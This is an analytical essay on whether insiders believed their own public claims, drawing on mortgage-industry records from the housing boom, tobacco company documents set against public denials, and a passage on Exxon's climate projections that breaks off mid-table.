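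Advisers and estate agents also gave different kinds of advice. An adviser's sales pitch rests on a general claim that skilled managers beat the market. He can believe this about everybody's money, including his own, and buy the same fund he sells. An estate agent needs no general theory to tell a client to accept an offer, so he can treat the sale of his own house as a separate matter without contradicting himself.

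Other studies that Linnainmaa and colleagues review fit this distinction fairly well. Consultants who design company pension plans give their own employees plans much like those they design for clients, and employees of fund companies put a disproportionate share of their pension savings into their employers' expensive funds. Pharmacists and chefs, by contrast, are more likely to buy cheaper store-label products than national brands. They can check what the products contain, and most of them don't need to believe in the brand to earn a living.

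Unlike the advisers, the hedge fund managers and Hoare's Bank also made money by being right about prices, and did not have to persuade customers that technology companies or the South Sea Company were sound investments. They were the clearest doubters here, which is consistent with the experiments on debaters and paid persuaders.

There are too few cases to say which of these differences matters most, since the trades differ in all of them at once. Estate agents would be a good group for separating them. They get quick feedback when they advise sellers on whether to accept an offer, but slow feedback when they encourage buyers to think of housing as a good long-term investment. If people keep profitable beliefs because feedback is slow, the agents who held out for a better price on their own homes should still have bought more property than other people before a crash.

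## What lenders and traders wrote during the housing boom

House purchases and share sales are some evidence of what people in mortgage finance expected of prices, but they reveal little about what those people thought of the loans they made and sold. The best evidence of their opinion of the loans is what they wrote at the time. Analysts at the big banks mostly treated a national fall in house prices as a remote danger in their research reports. In e-mails that became public after the crash, lenders and traders often described the loans as toxic or worthless.

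### What the banks' analysts expected

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, read reports that mortgage analysts at J.P. Morgan, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, UBS and Lehman Brothers wrote between 2004 and 2006. They separated two ways in which an analyst could have missed the crisis:

growth in foreclosures = (effect of house prices on foreclosures) × (change in house prices)

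An analyst might have underestimated how many borrowers would default if prices fell, or might have thought that prices would not fall.

Most of the analysts estimated the effect of a fall in house prices fairly accurately. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) reproduces estimates that Lehman's analysts made in August 2005 of losses on a pool of new subprime loans under five scenarios.

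| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% throughout | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% throughout | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Slowing to +5% by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

Over the next three years, house prices did slightly worse than in the meltdown scenario. By 2012, forecasters put losses on similar loans at about 22%. The analysts' estimate of the losses in a meltdown was fairly close, but they had given that scenario only a one-in-twenty chance.

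Weighting each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of 6.0%, close to the base case. If the analysts had given the meltdown a 50% chance and scaled the other scenarios down in proportion, the expected loss would have been 11.3%. So the same loss estimates could support buying or avoiding the securities, depending on a guess about house prices.

J.P. Morgan's analysts compared delinquency rates in cities where house prices had risen by different amounts. In April 2006, borrowers were behind on 20% of loans in Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen by 6% since the loans were made, and on 2% in Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen by 88%. Gerardi and colleagues extended the bank's estimates to a 20% fall in prices, which the analysts had not done, and got a delinquency rate of 35%. The actual rate for similar loans was 39%.

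The rating agency Standard & Poor's was the exception. In September 2005 it considered a fall in house prices of 30% on the coasts and 10% inland, and predicted lifetime losses of only 5.8%. Analysts at one of the banks replied that their estimate for the same scenario was more than twice as high.

### Why they thought a crash unlikely

In December 2005, analysts at one bank called the risk of a national decline in house prices remote, because prices had not fallen over a full year since at least 1972. Analysts at another bank had already pointed out that this was true only without adjusting for inflation. The optimists had a real argument, but it relied on a short history that included no boom of this size.

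J.P. Morgan's analysts were also slow to give up their optimism. Between December 2006 and September 2007, they published five updates whose titles said that house prices were stabilizing or near the bottom. The November 2007 title began with "UGLY!", and by May 2008 they expected prices to fall another 15%. Honest errors should go in both directions, and these analysts kept erring toward optimism. But the five updates probably repeated one mistake, so they are weaker evidence of bias than five independent forecasts would be.

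The reports are also not really internal records, because the banks wrote them for clients. In a published comment on Gerardi and colleagues, the economist Deborah Lucas called such reports "a sales tool". She doubts that the stated probabilities are evidence of what anyone believed, because predicting a crash would have amounted to telling clients to sell mortgage securities.

Her objection applies better to the probabilities than to the losses. Clients had data on individual loans and could check whether a loss estimate was sensible, but nobody could check whether the chance of a meltdown was 5% or 25%. The analysts estimated the losses accurately but were optimistic about the probabilities. A dishonest analyst would have done this, but a sincere one might have too, because it is easier to fool oneself about a number that nobody can check.

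There is also some evidence from private conversations. At the conference where the paper was discussed, the economist Jan Hatzius said that most market analysts he had spoken to refused to believe that house prices could fall nationally. This is second-hand, but the analysts had less reason to pretend to be optimistic with him than with their customers.

Lucas thinks investors knew large losses were possible and chose to take the risk. Nicholas Souleles, another commentator, says some lenders may have expected other people to bear the losses. Both explanations could be true even if no one thought a crash was likely. A trader who privately put the chance at 20% could have kept buying to earn a bonus if the crash didn't come.

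### The case that insiders were sincere

Foote and colleagues argue that the crisis did not result from insiders deceiving outsiders, because the insiders themselves lost heavily. By June 2008, Citigroup had lost $42.9 billion on mortgages, UBS $38.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $37.1 billion. The biggest winner was John Paulson, a hedge fund manager with no previous experience of mortgages, whose fund made $15 billion. He relied largely on a chart, which any banker could have drawn, showing that house prices were far above their long-run trend.

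They conclude that borrowers, lenders and investors behaved sensibly given their beliefs about house prices, and that economists cannot explain why those beliefs were so optimistic. This is a better argument that the optimism was sincere than that it was an honest mistake, since bankers who had talked themselves into it because it paid would have lost just as much money. The banks' losses also don't show what individual employees thought, since employees could collect bonuses for years before their bank lost anything.

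Academic economists disagreed at the time about whether houses were overpriced, so an intelligent person with no stake in the answer could have got it wrong. This gives some support to the view that insiders' optimism was an honest error. Unlike the economists, however, the bank analysts leaned heavily to one side.

One response, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, accepts that much of the professional money was badly invested but says this does not excuse the regulators, who let poorly informed households bet several times their wealth on houses. This objection is about responsibility rather than what insiders believed, so Austan Goolsbee's remarks on the earlier study are more relevant. He said lenders had let buyers lie about whether they would live in the homes they bought, which matters because people abandon second homes more readily. If so, some insiders knew the data they gave investors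 were wrong, even if they shared the investors' optimism about prices.

### Two floors of the same bank

UBS did not act on a warning from its own mortgage analysts. In 2005 they published work showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the lower-rated securities made from subprime loans. Other staff at the bank were packaging those same securities into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), and UBS kept many of the CDOs.

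A CDO pools securities instead of loans. Its safest claims are protected as long as most of the underlying securities do not fail together. The CDO staff estimated the risk of such a failure from past market data, which contained no national fall in house prices, and concluded that it was small. When prices fell everywhere, the securities failed together. According to Foote and colleagues, investors lost money on about 90% of the top-rated CDO claims issued in 2006, but on less than 10% of the top-rated securities made directly from mortgages.

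Foote and colleagues ask why the mortgage analysts didn't warn their coworkers, and suggest that the analysts may not have been heard or may have had no incentive to speak up. In Bénabou's model of shared denial, the CDO staff would have had reason to avoid the analysts. But ordinary poor communication would leave much the same records, so a researcher would need to find out whether anyone sent the CDO staff the analysis and, if so, how they replied.

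### Messages that show doubt

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, wrote in its 2011 report that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions". Cheng and colleagues quote this line as an example of the view they set out to test. Richard Bowen, a senior underwriter at Citigroup, told the commission that in 2006 he found that about 60% of the mortgages his unit was buying and reselling did not meet the bank's own standards, often because documents were missing. He sent a warning to senior executives in November 2007.

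The commission also obtained figures from Clayton Holdings, which checked samples of loans for the banks. Between January 2006 and June 2007, 28% of the loans it examined failed to meet the lender's guidelines, and the banks accepted 39% of those anyway. These figures covered more than 900,000 loans, so they are better evidence that the banks had been told about bad loans than any single e-mail.

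Employees of the rating agencies were blunter. In messages that a congressional committee published in 2008, a Standard & Poor's analyst complained that the agency's model did not capture half of the risk, then joked that the agency would rate a deal even if cows had structured it. In a December 2006 message, another employee hoped that they would all be rich and retired before the "house of cards" fell. Both writers evidently distrusted the products. But the second was writing about CDOs, months after house prices had peaked, so the message is weak evidence of what he or she had expected of housing in 2005.

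### Angelo Mozilo's e-mails

Angelo Mozilo was chief executive of Countrywide, the largest American mortgage lender. In the spring of 2006, he told colleagues that he had never seen a more toxic product than the company's subprime loans that covered the full price of a house. At an investor conference in May, he called another product, a loan that let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed, a sound investment. In September he wrote that Countrywide was "flying blind" on these loans.

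The Securities and Exchange Commission sued Mozilo and two colleagues in 2009. It alleged that they had misled investors about Countrywide's lending, and that Mozilo had sold shares while knowing more than the public did. He settled for $67.5 million in October 2010, days before the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. Prosecutors later dropped a criminal investigation.

This is closer to knowing denial than the rating-agency messages are, because the same person made the private and public statements about the same product within a few months. But the case is still not clear, because "flying blind" means not knowing how the loans would perform, and he wrote the "toxic" e-mails while pressing his staff to tighten their standards. In July 2006, he also told analysts that he had never seen a soft landing in housing in 53 years. He seems to have been more worried about some of his products than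 he admitted, but fairly open about his worries over the market.

### Bad loans in a safe market

Someone could think a pool of loans was garbage and still expect it to lose very little. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans of $200,000, each for the full price of a house. If a borrower defaults, the lender sells the house and pays 10% of the sale price in costs. This example keeps the number of defaults fixed, although in practice it rises when prices fall.

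| | House prices rise 10% | House prices fall 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Good pool: 10 borrowers default | 0.1% of the pool lost | 2.8% lost |
| Bad pool: 30 borrowers default | 0.3% lost | 8.4% lost |

When prices rise, each repossessed house brings in $198,000 after costs, so the lender loses only $2,000 on a default. The bad pool therefore does much better in a rising market than the good pool does in a falling one. A trader who expected prices to rise could disparage the borrowers, the paperwork and the lender in an e-mail and still buy a second home without contradicting himself.

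Whatever a lender or trader expected house prices to do, he lied to investors if he told them that loans met standards he knew they didn't meet. The disclosed messages are much better evidence of this dishonesty than of a secret expectation of a national crash.

### The trial of Ralph Cioffi and Matthew Tannin

Ralph Cioffi and Matthew Tannin managed two Bear Stearns hedge funds that borrowed heavily to buy CDOs and similar securities. The funds collapsed in the summer of 2007 and investors lost more than $1 billion. In June 2008, federal prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy and fraud, and Cioffi with insider trading as well.

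The prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the two managers had knowingly misled investors about the funds and intended to deceive them. They did not have to show that the managers had foreseen the financial crisis. For the insider trading charge, they had to show that Cioffi had moved his own money because of important information that other investors lacked.

The main evidence came from a few weeks in the spring of 2007, and each part of it could be read in two ways.

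| Evidence | As a sign of deceit | As a sign of ordinary worry |
|---|---|---|
| In March, Cioffi wrote that he feared the markets and leaned towards expecting a meltdown in "our world", if not in the wider economy | He expected his funds to fail | He was comparing a possible meltdown with a possible buying opportunity |
| On 22 April, Tannin wrote from a private account that the funds should close if a new analysis of CDOs was anywhere near right | He thought the funds were finished, and hid the message | He was working out what would follow if the analysis was right |
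| On 25 April, Tannin told investors that he was comfortable with the funds' position | He said the opposite of what he believed | He had decided that the analysis was too gloomy |
| Cioffi moved $2 million of his roughly $6 million out of the riskier fund | He was rescuing his own savings | He left about two-thirds behind, and moved the rest to another Bear Stearns fund that he supervised |

Moving his own money looks like a test of what he believed, but it is hard to interpret. Someone certain that the fund would collapse would want to withdraw everything, though that would have alarmed investors and his employer. Someone fairly confident in the fund would have less reason to move any money, unless he wanted to support the other fund. Foote and colleagues note that Bear Stearns executives were major investors in the two failed funds, which is evidence against a general plan to leave customers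 with the losses.

Tannin may also have believed both things he said in April. He wrote the gloomy e-mail on a Sunday and reassured investors on a call that Wednesday. In between, he had to prepare the case for staying in the funds. If he was undecided, doing so could have made him more optimistic, much as preparation shifted the debaters' beliefs. His optimism on the call would then have been sincere but motivated.

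The jury acquitted both men of all charges in November 2009, and jurors told reporters that the prosecution had left them with reasonable doubt. The verdict was reasonable given the evidence, but it doesn't establish that the managers were sincere, because a juror who thought it 75% likely that they had lied would still have had to acquit. A historian could fairly conclude from the same estimate that they probably lied. In 2012 the two men settled a civil case over the same events for about $1 million between them, without admitting wrongdoing.

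### How lawsuits select the documents

Defence lawyers in the Bear Stearns trial urged the jury to read the messages in full, but most readers of disclosed e-mails see only the lines that one side quoted. Cheng and colleagues give four examples of lawsuits that revealed derogatory messages about mortgage products. Banks that had bought such products filed two of them, and public authorities filed the other two. The plaintiffs all had a reason to look for contemptuous messages but no reason to count those that expressed confidence.

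The damning messages quoted in a legal complaint don't show how common doubts were at a firm. Suppose two firms have 1,000 employees each, that every employee sends 5,000 messages a year, and that each employee with serious doubts writes ten damning messages. At one firm, 5% of the staff have such doubts, so its archive contains 500 damning messages among five million. At the other, half do, and the archive contains 5,000. A lawyer could find 20 quotations at either firm, and the two complaints would look equally bad. To tell the firms apart, a researcher would need a random sample of the messages or a count of how many people expressed doubts.

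The messages made public through lawsuits also come mostly from deals that lost money, because those are the deals people sue over. Traders probably mocked plenty of deals that later paid out in full, but those messages stayed private. Readers therefore see an unusually high proportion of warnings that came true. Settlements also leave gaps, because a company that settles early may never have to produce its records in court.

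Selection can also leave out evidence that would have helped the prosecution. In November 2006, months before the e-mails at the centre of the trial, Tannin wrote a diary-like message in his personal e-mail account describing a wave of fear that the fund might blow up. The jury never saw it because the judge ruled that the search warrant for the account was too broad.

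## Tobacco companies: internal knowledge and public denial

Lawsuits against the cigarette makers have produced more than 14 million internal documents, according to *What Is Our Story?* (McDaniel and Malone, 2015). This is a much longer record than the few weeks of messages that the prosecution of the two Bear Stearns managers mainly relied on. The documents leave little doubt that many company scientists accepted that smoking causes disease decades before their employers admitted it. They provide less evidence about whether the executives, lawyers and sales staff believed the denials they repeated.

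### Private and public statements, 1953 to 1998

In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers on smoking and cancer. He concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. He also thought tobacco probably contained carcinogens, although he called the animal tests inconclusive.

Late that year, the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a response to public alarm and hired a public relations firm. On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers. They told readers that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, that they believed their products were not injurious to health, and that they would pay for research into the question.

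The table sets some later private statements beside public ones from about the same time.

| Date | Inside the companies | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | A British American Tobacco scientist visits researchers in the US and Canada, and reports that all but one of those he met believe smoking causes lung cancer | A Philip Morris executive says there is "not one shred of conclusive evidence" for the link |
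| 1962–63 | Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, calls the evidence against smoking "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant" | R.J. Reynolds tells a schoolteacher that medical science has been unable to establish a direct causal link with any disease |
| 1963 | Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's top lawyer, writes that nicotine is addictive and that the company is in the business of selling it | The industry denies for another three decades that smoking is addictive |
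| 1969 | A Brown & Williamson memo describes doubt as "our product" | American Tobacco calls the case against cigarettes "a bum rap" in an advertisement |
| 1978 | A British American Tobacco memo notes that most habitual smokers compensate when they switch to a weaker brand | The companies promote low-tar brands to smokers worried about their health |
| 1991–94 | An R.J. Reynolds research report says "we are basically in the nicotine business" | Chief executives tell Congress that they do not think cigarettes are addictive |

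Most of these contrasts are between statements by different people, and some are between statements by different companies. The British visitor met scientists from both inside and outside the industry, so his report doesn't reflect only the views of tobacco employees. Both of the 1962–63 statements came from R.J. Reynolds, but whoever answered schoolteachers' letters there may never have read Rodgman's report. Even the person who wrote the 1969 memo could have shared the doubt he proposed to spread.

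Lawyers also chose many of the best-known quotations, as they did in the mortgage cases. Connecticut's legal team, for example, assembled 116 documents for a 1998 lawsuit under the title "Statement of Defendants' Misrepresentations". The companies' publishing record is less affected by this selection. Of the more than 63,000 citations in a US government database on smoking and health, fewer than 100 were to papers by 29 leading industry scientists, executives and research officials. Rodgman wrote in 1962 that much of his department's data remained unpublished because it concerned carcinogens or patentable material.

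The 1978 and 1991 documents were evidence in the federal government's racketeering case against the industry, and the D.C. Circuit's appeal decision, *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), quotes both. The evidence on low-tar cigarettes is especially damaging because for some time the companies understood the problem better than outside scientists did. A smoker who switches to a weaker cigarette tends to inhale more deeply or smoke more to get the usual dose of nicotine, and so takes in more tar than the packet implies. Outside scientists barely knew about this, so the companies could not have been waiting for them to settle a controversy over it.

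The chief executives who testified in 1994 said they thought nicotine was not addictive, so evidence that it is addictive could not by itself show that they had lied. On 29 January 1998, several chief executives conceded to a House committee that nicotine was addictive or that smoking caused health problems such as lung cancer (*The First Time Tobacco Executives Admitted Smoking Is Bad for You*, Nautilus, 2026). They included Steven Goldstone of RJR Nabisco, the parent of R.J. Reynolds. That same year, however, a senior R.J. Reynolds scientist testified that science had not established that smoking by itself causes disease. Geoffrey Bible, the chairman of Philip Morris, said he did not know whether anyone had died from smoking.

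### What the court found, and whose knowledge counted

Judge Gladys Kessler decided the racketeering case in 2006 after a nine-month non-jury trial with almost 14,000 exhibits. She found that the companies had knowingly and intentionally deceived smokers. She wrote that they had known many of the facts about their product for at least 50 years, according to extracts from her opinion published by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

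Her findings covered seven kinds of deception, including false denials that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive and that secondhand smoke is harmful. But she found that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately held back workable designs for less dangerous cigarettes.

Fraud requires intent, so the courts had to decide whose state of mind counted as the company's. In its closing brief, the U.S. Department of Justice (2005) argued that a company knows what its employees and agents collectively know. On this view, a company can know that an announcement is false even if the press officer who made it does not. The department also argued that individual employees of every defendant had intended to defraud.

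The D.C. Circuit judges doubted that a court could establish a company's intent to deceive by combining what different people knew. They looked instead to the officers and employees who had made, ordered or approved each statement. But they allowed Judge Kessler to infer what these people knew. If a company's research shows that smoking is addictive, employees throughout the company acknowledge this in memos, and the chief executive then says that smoking is not addictive, a judge may conclude that he meant to deceive, even without proof that he saw the memos.

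The judges added that such executives had at least shown reckless disregard for the truth, which was enough for liability. This standard can cover some motivated believers as well as liars. For example, an executive who avoids the laboratory's reports so that he can keep speaking confidently may be sincere but still reckless.

The companies disputed the courts' finding that they had intended fraud. The *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010) from Altria Group, the parent of Philip Morris, asked the Supreme Court whether a company could intend fraud without evidence that any particular person in it did. R.J. Reynolds (2010) claimed that nobody had even alleged that an individual said something he believed to be false. The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeals in June 2010, according to the case history printed with the D.C. Circuit decision.

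R.J. Reynolds' claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence about Joseph Cullman, the head of Philip Morris. He denied in a 1971 television interview that cigarettes were a hazard to pregnant women or their babies, although his research chief, Helmut Wakeham, had given him information to the contrary two years earlier. For most of the other executives, though, Kessler relied on indirect evidence: their seniority and what people around them knew.

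This kind of inference can be convincing about a company and still leave doubt about individuals. Suppose ten executives each deny that smoking causes cancer, and the evidence makes it 70% likely that each of them knew better. If their beliefs are independent, the chance that all ten were sincere is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. We could then be almost certain that at least one of them lied, but we should still expect about three to have been sincere, without being able to say which three. The conclusion about the company would be weaker if all ten had relied on the same reassuring colleague, because they could then all have been sincerely wrong.

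### What named individuals knew

William Kloepfer ran public relations at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body. He warned its president that their basic position was open to the charge of "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". In 1977 a Philip Morris lawyer warned Cullman that researchers the companies had sponsored had concluded that exposure to cigarette smoke causes emphysema.

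William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for 18 years, testified that he had never talked with a scientist there who said that smoking doesn't cause disease. When he discussed the evidence with executives, they generally asked how the company should respond and didn't challenge the evidence. Kessler found him credible, but he was describing other people's beliefs at one company from 1976 onwards.

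These are a few people from an industry that employed many thousands. There is very strong evidence that the companies knew, but the evidence about any particular executive is often only that someone in his position must have known.

### The case for partial sincerity

Sincere doubt that smoking caused lung cancer was easier to defend in 1953 than later. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer for the industry, recalled that many tobacco officials at the time expected the claims about lung cancer to prove false. In a Gallup poll in January 1954, only 41% of Americans said that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. Teague's review contained many qualifications, so some of the executives behind the Frank Statement may have believed what they said.

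While planning that statement, the companies agreed not to advertise any brand as "less likely to cause you-know-what", in the words of their public relations firm. People might talk this way about a danger they would rather not name, or about a scare they think is unfair and do not want to spread.

This defence had become much weaker at R.J. Reynolds by 1962, when Rodgman called the evidence overwhelming. It weakened everywhere after the Surgeon General's 1964 report, which estimated that an average smoker was nine or ten times as likely as a non-smoker to develop lung cancer. Anyone who still doubted in the 1970s had certainly heard the report's conclusion and needed a reason to reject it.

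The companies usually justified their denials by saying that statistics cannot prove cause and effect. A person can think it 95% likely that smoking causes cancer and still say that nobody has proved it, if they reserve the word "proof" for an experiment that shows how the disease develops. Some scientists do hold similarly strict views. But someone who sincerely wanted stricter proof would probably look for it.

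The industry's joint research body mostly did not study smoking and health. Its scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, testified in 1960 that it had conducted no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke was carcinogenic. He refused to fund animal experiments because he thought them relevant only to animals, and the body paid for no studies of disease among smokers either. His position ruled out most ways of getting the proof he demanded. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists it funded said that their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

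Even so, Little may have been sincere, since someone convinced that cigarettes were harmless would also have thought such studies a waste of money. Wakeham, the research director at Philip Morris, was closer to the companies' own laboratories and more candid. He wrote in 1970 that the industry was interested in evidence that it believed contradicted the link between smoking and disease.

Sincere doubt is more plausible about secondhand smoke than about smoking, because the effect is much smaller. Bero, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, cites a European study that found a 16% higher risk of lung cancer among non-smokers married to smokers. She also notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency revised its 1992 risk assessment in response to valid criticisms. A company scientist could therefore have had real objections to the research. But notes from a 1988 industry meeting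 in London describe a plan to recruit scientists around the world to "keep the controversy alive". The planners had chosen the result before anyone had done the work.

Legal advice is another explanation for the companies' behaviour. An internal Tobacco Institute memo described the claim that smoking is addictive as "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", since a company could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. An executive whose lawyers had told him never to admit harm might have kept quiet whatever he thought, so his silence isn't evidence of what he believed. But many executives denied the harm when they could have declined to comment, and legal advice doesn't make those denials sincere.

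The best reason to think that some staff believed the denial is the division of labour within the companies. Chemists read the research, lawyers decided what could be disclosed, and salesmen sold cigarettes. A salesman in Ohio had no obvious way to learn what Rodgman had written. This argument is weaker for people near the top, such as Cullman, who received warnings directly. Farone also testified that marketing staff at Philip Morris, like scientists and executives there, accepted that nicotine was the main cause of addiction to smoking.

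### Real doubts about nicotine

The clearest signs of sincere disagreement concern addiction. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) compares 153 documents, most of them from Philip Morris, with the company's public statements before and after it admitted in 2000 that nicotine was addictive.

Company documents from 1995 and 1996 argued that nicotine was only one cause of smoking behaviour. They pointed out that nicotine patches and gum often failed to help people quit, and that some social smokers never became addicted. They concluded that calling nicotine addictive might be good public health but did "not appear to be good science".

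Some of this may have been preparation for court, since a related presentation later circulated among the company's senior lawyers. The work of the company's Addiction Consensus Group is harder to explain that way. Philip Morris set up this panel of pharmacologists and psychologists in 2000, partly to help design its products, and by then the company had stopped trying to deny addiction in public. The group still found the evidence that people smoke for nicotine's effects on the brain "not compelling", and gave equal weight to psychological and social causes.

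Many independent researchers now think that social and environmental cues matter at least as much as nicotine, so the company's scientists were probably sincere in doubting that nicotine explained everything. Their doubt was much narrower than the one their employer had expressed in public. Believing that smoking is addictive for several reasons does not support an executive's claim to Congress that it isn't addictive at all.

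The timing of the public admission also suggests that it had little to do with changing beliefs. In 1998 Philip Morris and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. The federal government filed its racketeering case in 1999, and several weeks later Philip Morris said on its website that cigarette smoking was addictive in the common sense of the word. It then argued in court that the judge had no future fraud to prevent because the company now informed smokers. Elias and colleagues add that the company hoped such warnings would protect it from smokers' lawsuits.

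Philip Morris announced on its website in 1999 that an overwhelming medical consensus held that smoking caused lung cancer. When a shareholder took this as an admission, the company denied that it was one in a letter sent on its behalf to the Securities and Exchange Commission in February 2000. In 2002, four of the five largest cigarette makers were still questioning in court filings whether smoking causes disease. Companies had kept up the denial for decades because they feared lawsuits, and Philip Morris changed its public position once its legal calculation changed.

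### What employees made of the new story

Philip Morris addressed its denials to its own staff as well as its customers. In a section of a 1979 employee manual called "The Open Question", the company told staff that statistical associations could not establish that smoking causes disease. Managers later told employees who had worked there for 20 years the opposite.

McDaniel and Malone studied this change using 200 company documents, most of them from 1999 to 2002. Managers now presented Philip Morris as a responsible company and said that its views on smoking had evolved. McDaniel and Malone call this claim false because the company had recognised the danger for 50 years.

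Even before the change, staff did not entirely trust their managers. In a 1998 survey of the American cigarette business, employees rated statements from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("absolutely"). Managers counted an average of 3.8 or more as a strength and 3.2 or less as a weakness. Employees gave an average of 3.8 to the statement that the company was socially responsible, 3.4 to the statement that it was honest, and 2.8 to the statement that you could believe what senior management said.

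Employees might have given management a low score because they distrusted their bosses over pay or job cuts, so the score does not show that they had recognized the denial as false. The later reactions are just as hard to interpret. Company planners reported in 1999 that employees were confused about the company's position on health. In 2003 most members of an employee focus group disliked an advertisement that said light cigarettes were no safer than others, and one asked why the company was trying to get rid of its customers. That person seems to have been worried about sales, and could have been worried even while knowing that the advertisement was true.

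Some Philip Morris staff took the new story seriously. Between 1999 and 2002, employees submitted about 200 ideas for reducing smoking by young people. Those the company rejected included a national minimum smoking age of 21 and a commercial in which a child sees his future self using an oxygen tank. One employee proposed that the company stop making cigarettes and close its plants. The employees who volunteered ideas were probably not typical, but at least a few of them thought the company's product did serious harm.

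People in the industry could also have found ways to live with this knowledge. A speaker at a company workshop described the new story as a philosophical basis for selling a dangerous product responsibly, and employees in the focus groups wanted advertisements to present smoking as a choice. Someone who accepts this reasoning does not need to believe that cigarettes are safe. If people in the industry were deceiving themselves, it may have been about whether their work was justified, and a researcher looking for false beliefs about cancer would miss that.

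### Whether executives smoked

The obvious way to judge tobacco executives' beliefs from their personal behavior is to check whether they smoked, but no study seems to have counted how many did and compared them with similar people in other industries. Anecdotes about individual executives cannot replace that comparison.

Whether an executive smoked would be a poor test of whether he thought cigarettes were safe, because people who want to stop often can't. Suppose 40% of executives who thought cigarettes were safe smoked, as did 30% of those who knew better, because they had started young. Learning that an executive smoked would multiply the odds that he thought cigarettes were safe by only 1.3, raising a 50% probability to 57%. Better evidence would be whether staff in the companies' laboratories tried to quit sooner than chemists elsewhere, or what executives told their children about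 smoking.

### How denial worked without belief

The industry's denial consisted partly of agreed wording. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, described its strategy over nearly 20 years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He thought this was working in court and in politics but failing with the public, who needed more believable alternatives. He suggested two: that smokers differ from other people in ways that make them ill, and that many factors cause the diseases people blame on smoking. A spokesman could repeat either one accurately without having any opinion about cancer.

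The companies could also find people who sincerely doubted the link between cigarettes and disease. They chose the scientific board of their joint research body, and no one known to favour the link served on the original board. The members did not have to change their minds or lie. Through this deliberate selection, people who may have known better gave a platform to people who honestly disagreed.

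Tobacco company lawyers limited the evidence that other employees had to confront. Bero found that lawyers and executives, rather than scientists, controlled the industry's research on secondhand smoke. At Brown & Williamson, the legal department screened scientific reports from affiliated companies. In 1986 its lawyer J. K. Wells advised that British American Tobacco should stop producing information abroad that would help people who sued. Controls like these keep evidence from courts, but they also let employees such as sales managers work for years without reading troubling research.

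Mortgage firms needed sincere believers more than tobacco companies did. A bank that kept mortgage securities lost money if house prices fell, whatever its customers thought, but a cigarette company could keep making money from a product it knew was deadly as long as smokers kept buying it and juries did not hold it responsible. In Bénabou's model, people avoid bad news because it lowers what they expect to receive. News that cigarettes cause cancer threatened tobacco executives' income mainly if the public accepted it too, so the executives had more to gain from controlling what the public believed than from deceiving themselves.

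The companies also had commercial reasons to find out the truth about smoking. They could not adjust the nicotine in a cigarette, or design a low-tar brand that would satisfy an addicted smoker, without understanding how people smoked and why they could not stop. Accurate beliefs were therefore more useful to the companies' scientists than to their press officers, which plausibly explains why the clearest private statements come from scientists. Those statements may also stand out because lawyers and judges searched hardest for what scientists had written.

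Each company's denial depended on the others also denying, because an admission by one could be used in lawsuits against all of them. Liggett, one of the smaller manufacturers, eventually admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and it cooperated with the state and federal governments against its former allies. Judge Kessler found that Liggett had withdrawn from the conspiracy, and she did not impose an injunction on it.

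## Oil companies: accurate projections and public doubt

Exxon's scientists, like the tobacco companies' chemists, recognised a danger that their employer later played down in public. But they published much of their work in scientific journals, which the chemists rarely did, so Exxon did not simply keep their findings secret.

Most of the evidence concerns ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999. In 2015 journalists published internal memos showing that Exxon scientists had discussed global warming since the late 1970s, and the company released documents of its own. No other company's public records contain as many forecasts of warming.

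### Testing Exxon's forecasts

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers for forecasts that they could check against later temperatures. They found 16 projections in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

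One of the graphs comes from a 1982 briefing that Exxon marked as proprietary and circulated widely among its managers. The graph implies that the world would be 1.3°C warmer at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than at 450.

The researchers compared each temperature projection with observed temperatures from its publication until 2019, or until the projection ended if that was earlier. They fitted a straight line to each of the two series and counted the projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the slopes included zero.

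A forecaster could fail this test by misjudging how much fuel people would burn, even if he understood the climate perfectly. The researchers therefore made a second comparison, which allows for that mistake:

implied warming per doubling of CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Forcing is the extra heating that human activity causes, measured in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.7. If the temperature rises by 0.8°C while forcing rises by 1.6, for example, the implied warming per doubling is 1.85°C.

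The share of accurate projections depends on the comparison and on whether several scenarios from one graph count separately.

| | Warming per decade | Warming per doubling of CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Each projection counted separately | 10 of 16 accurate (63%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
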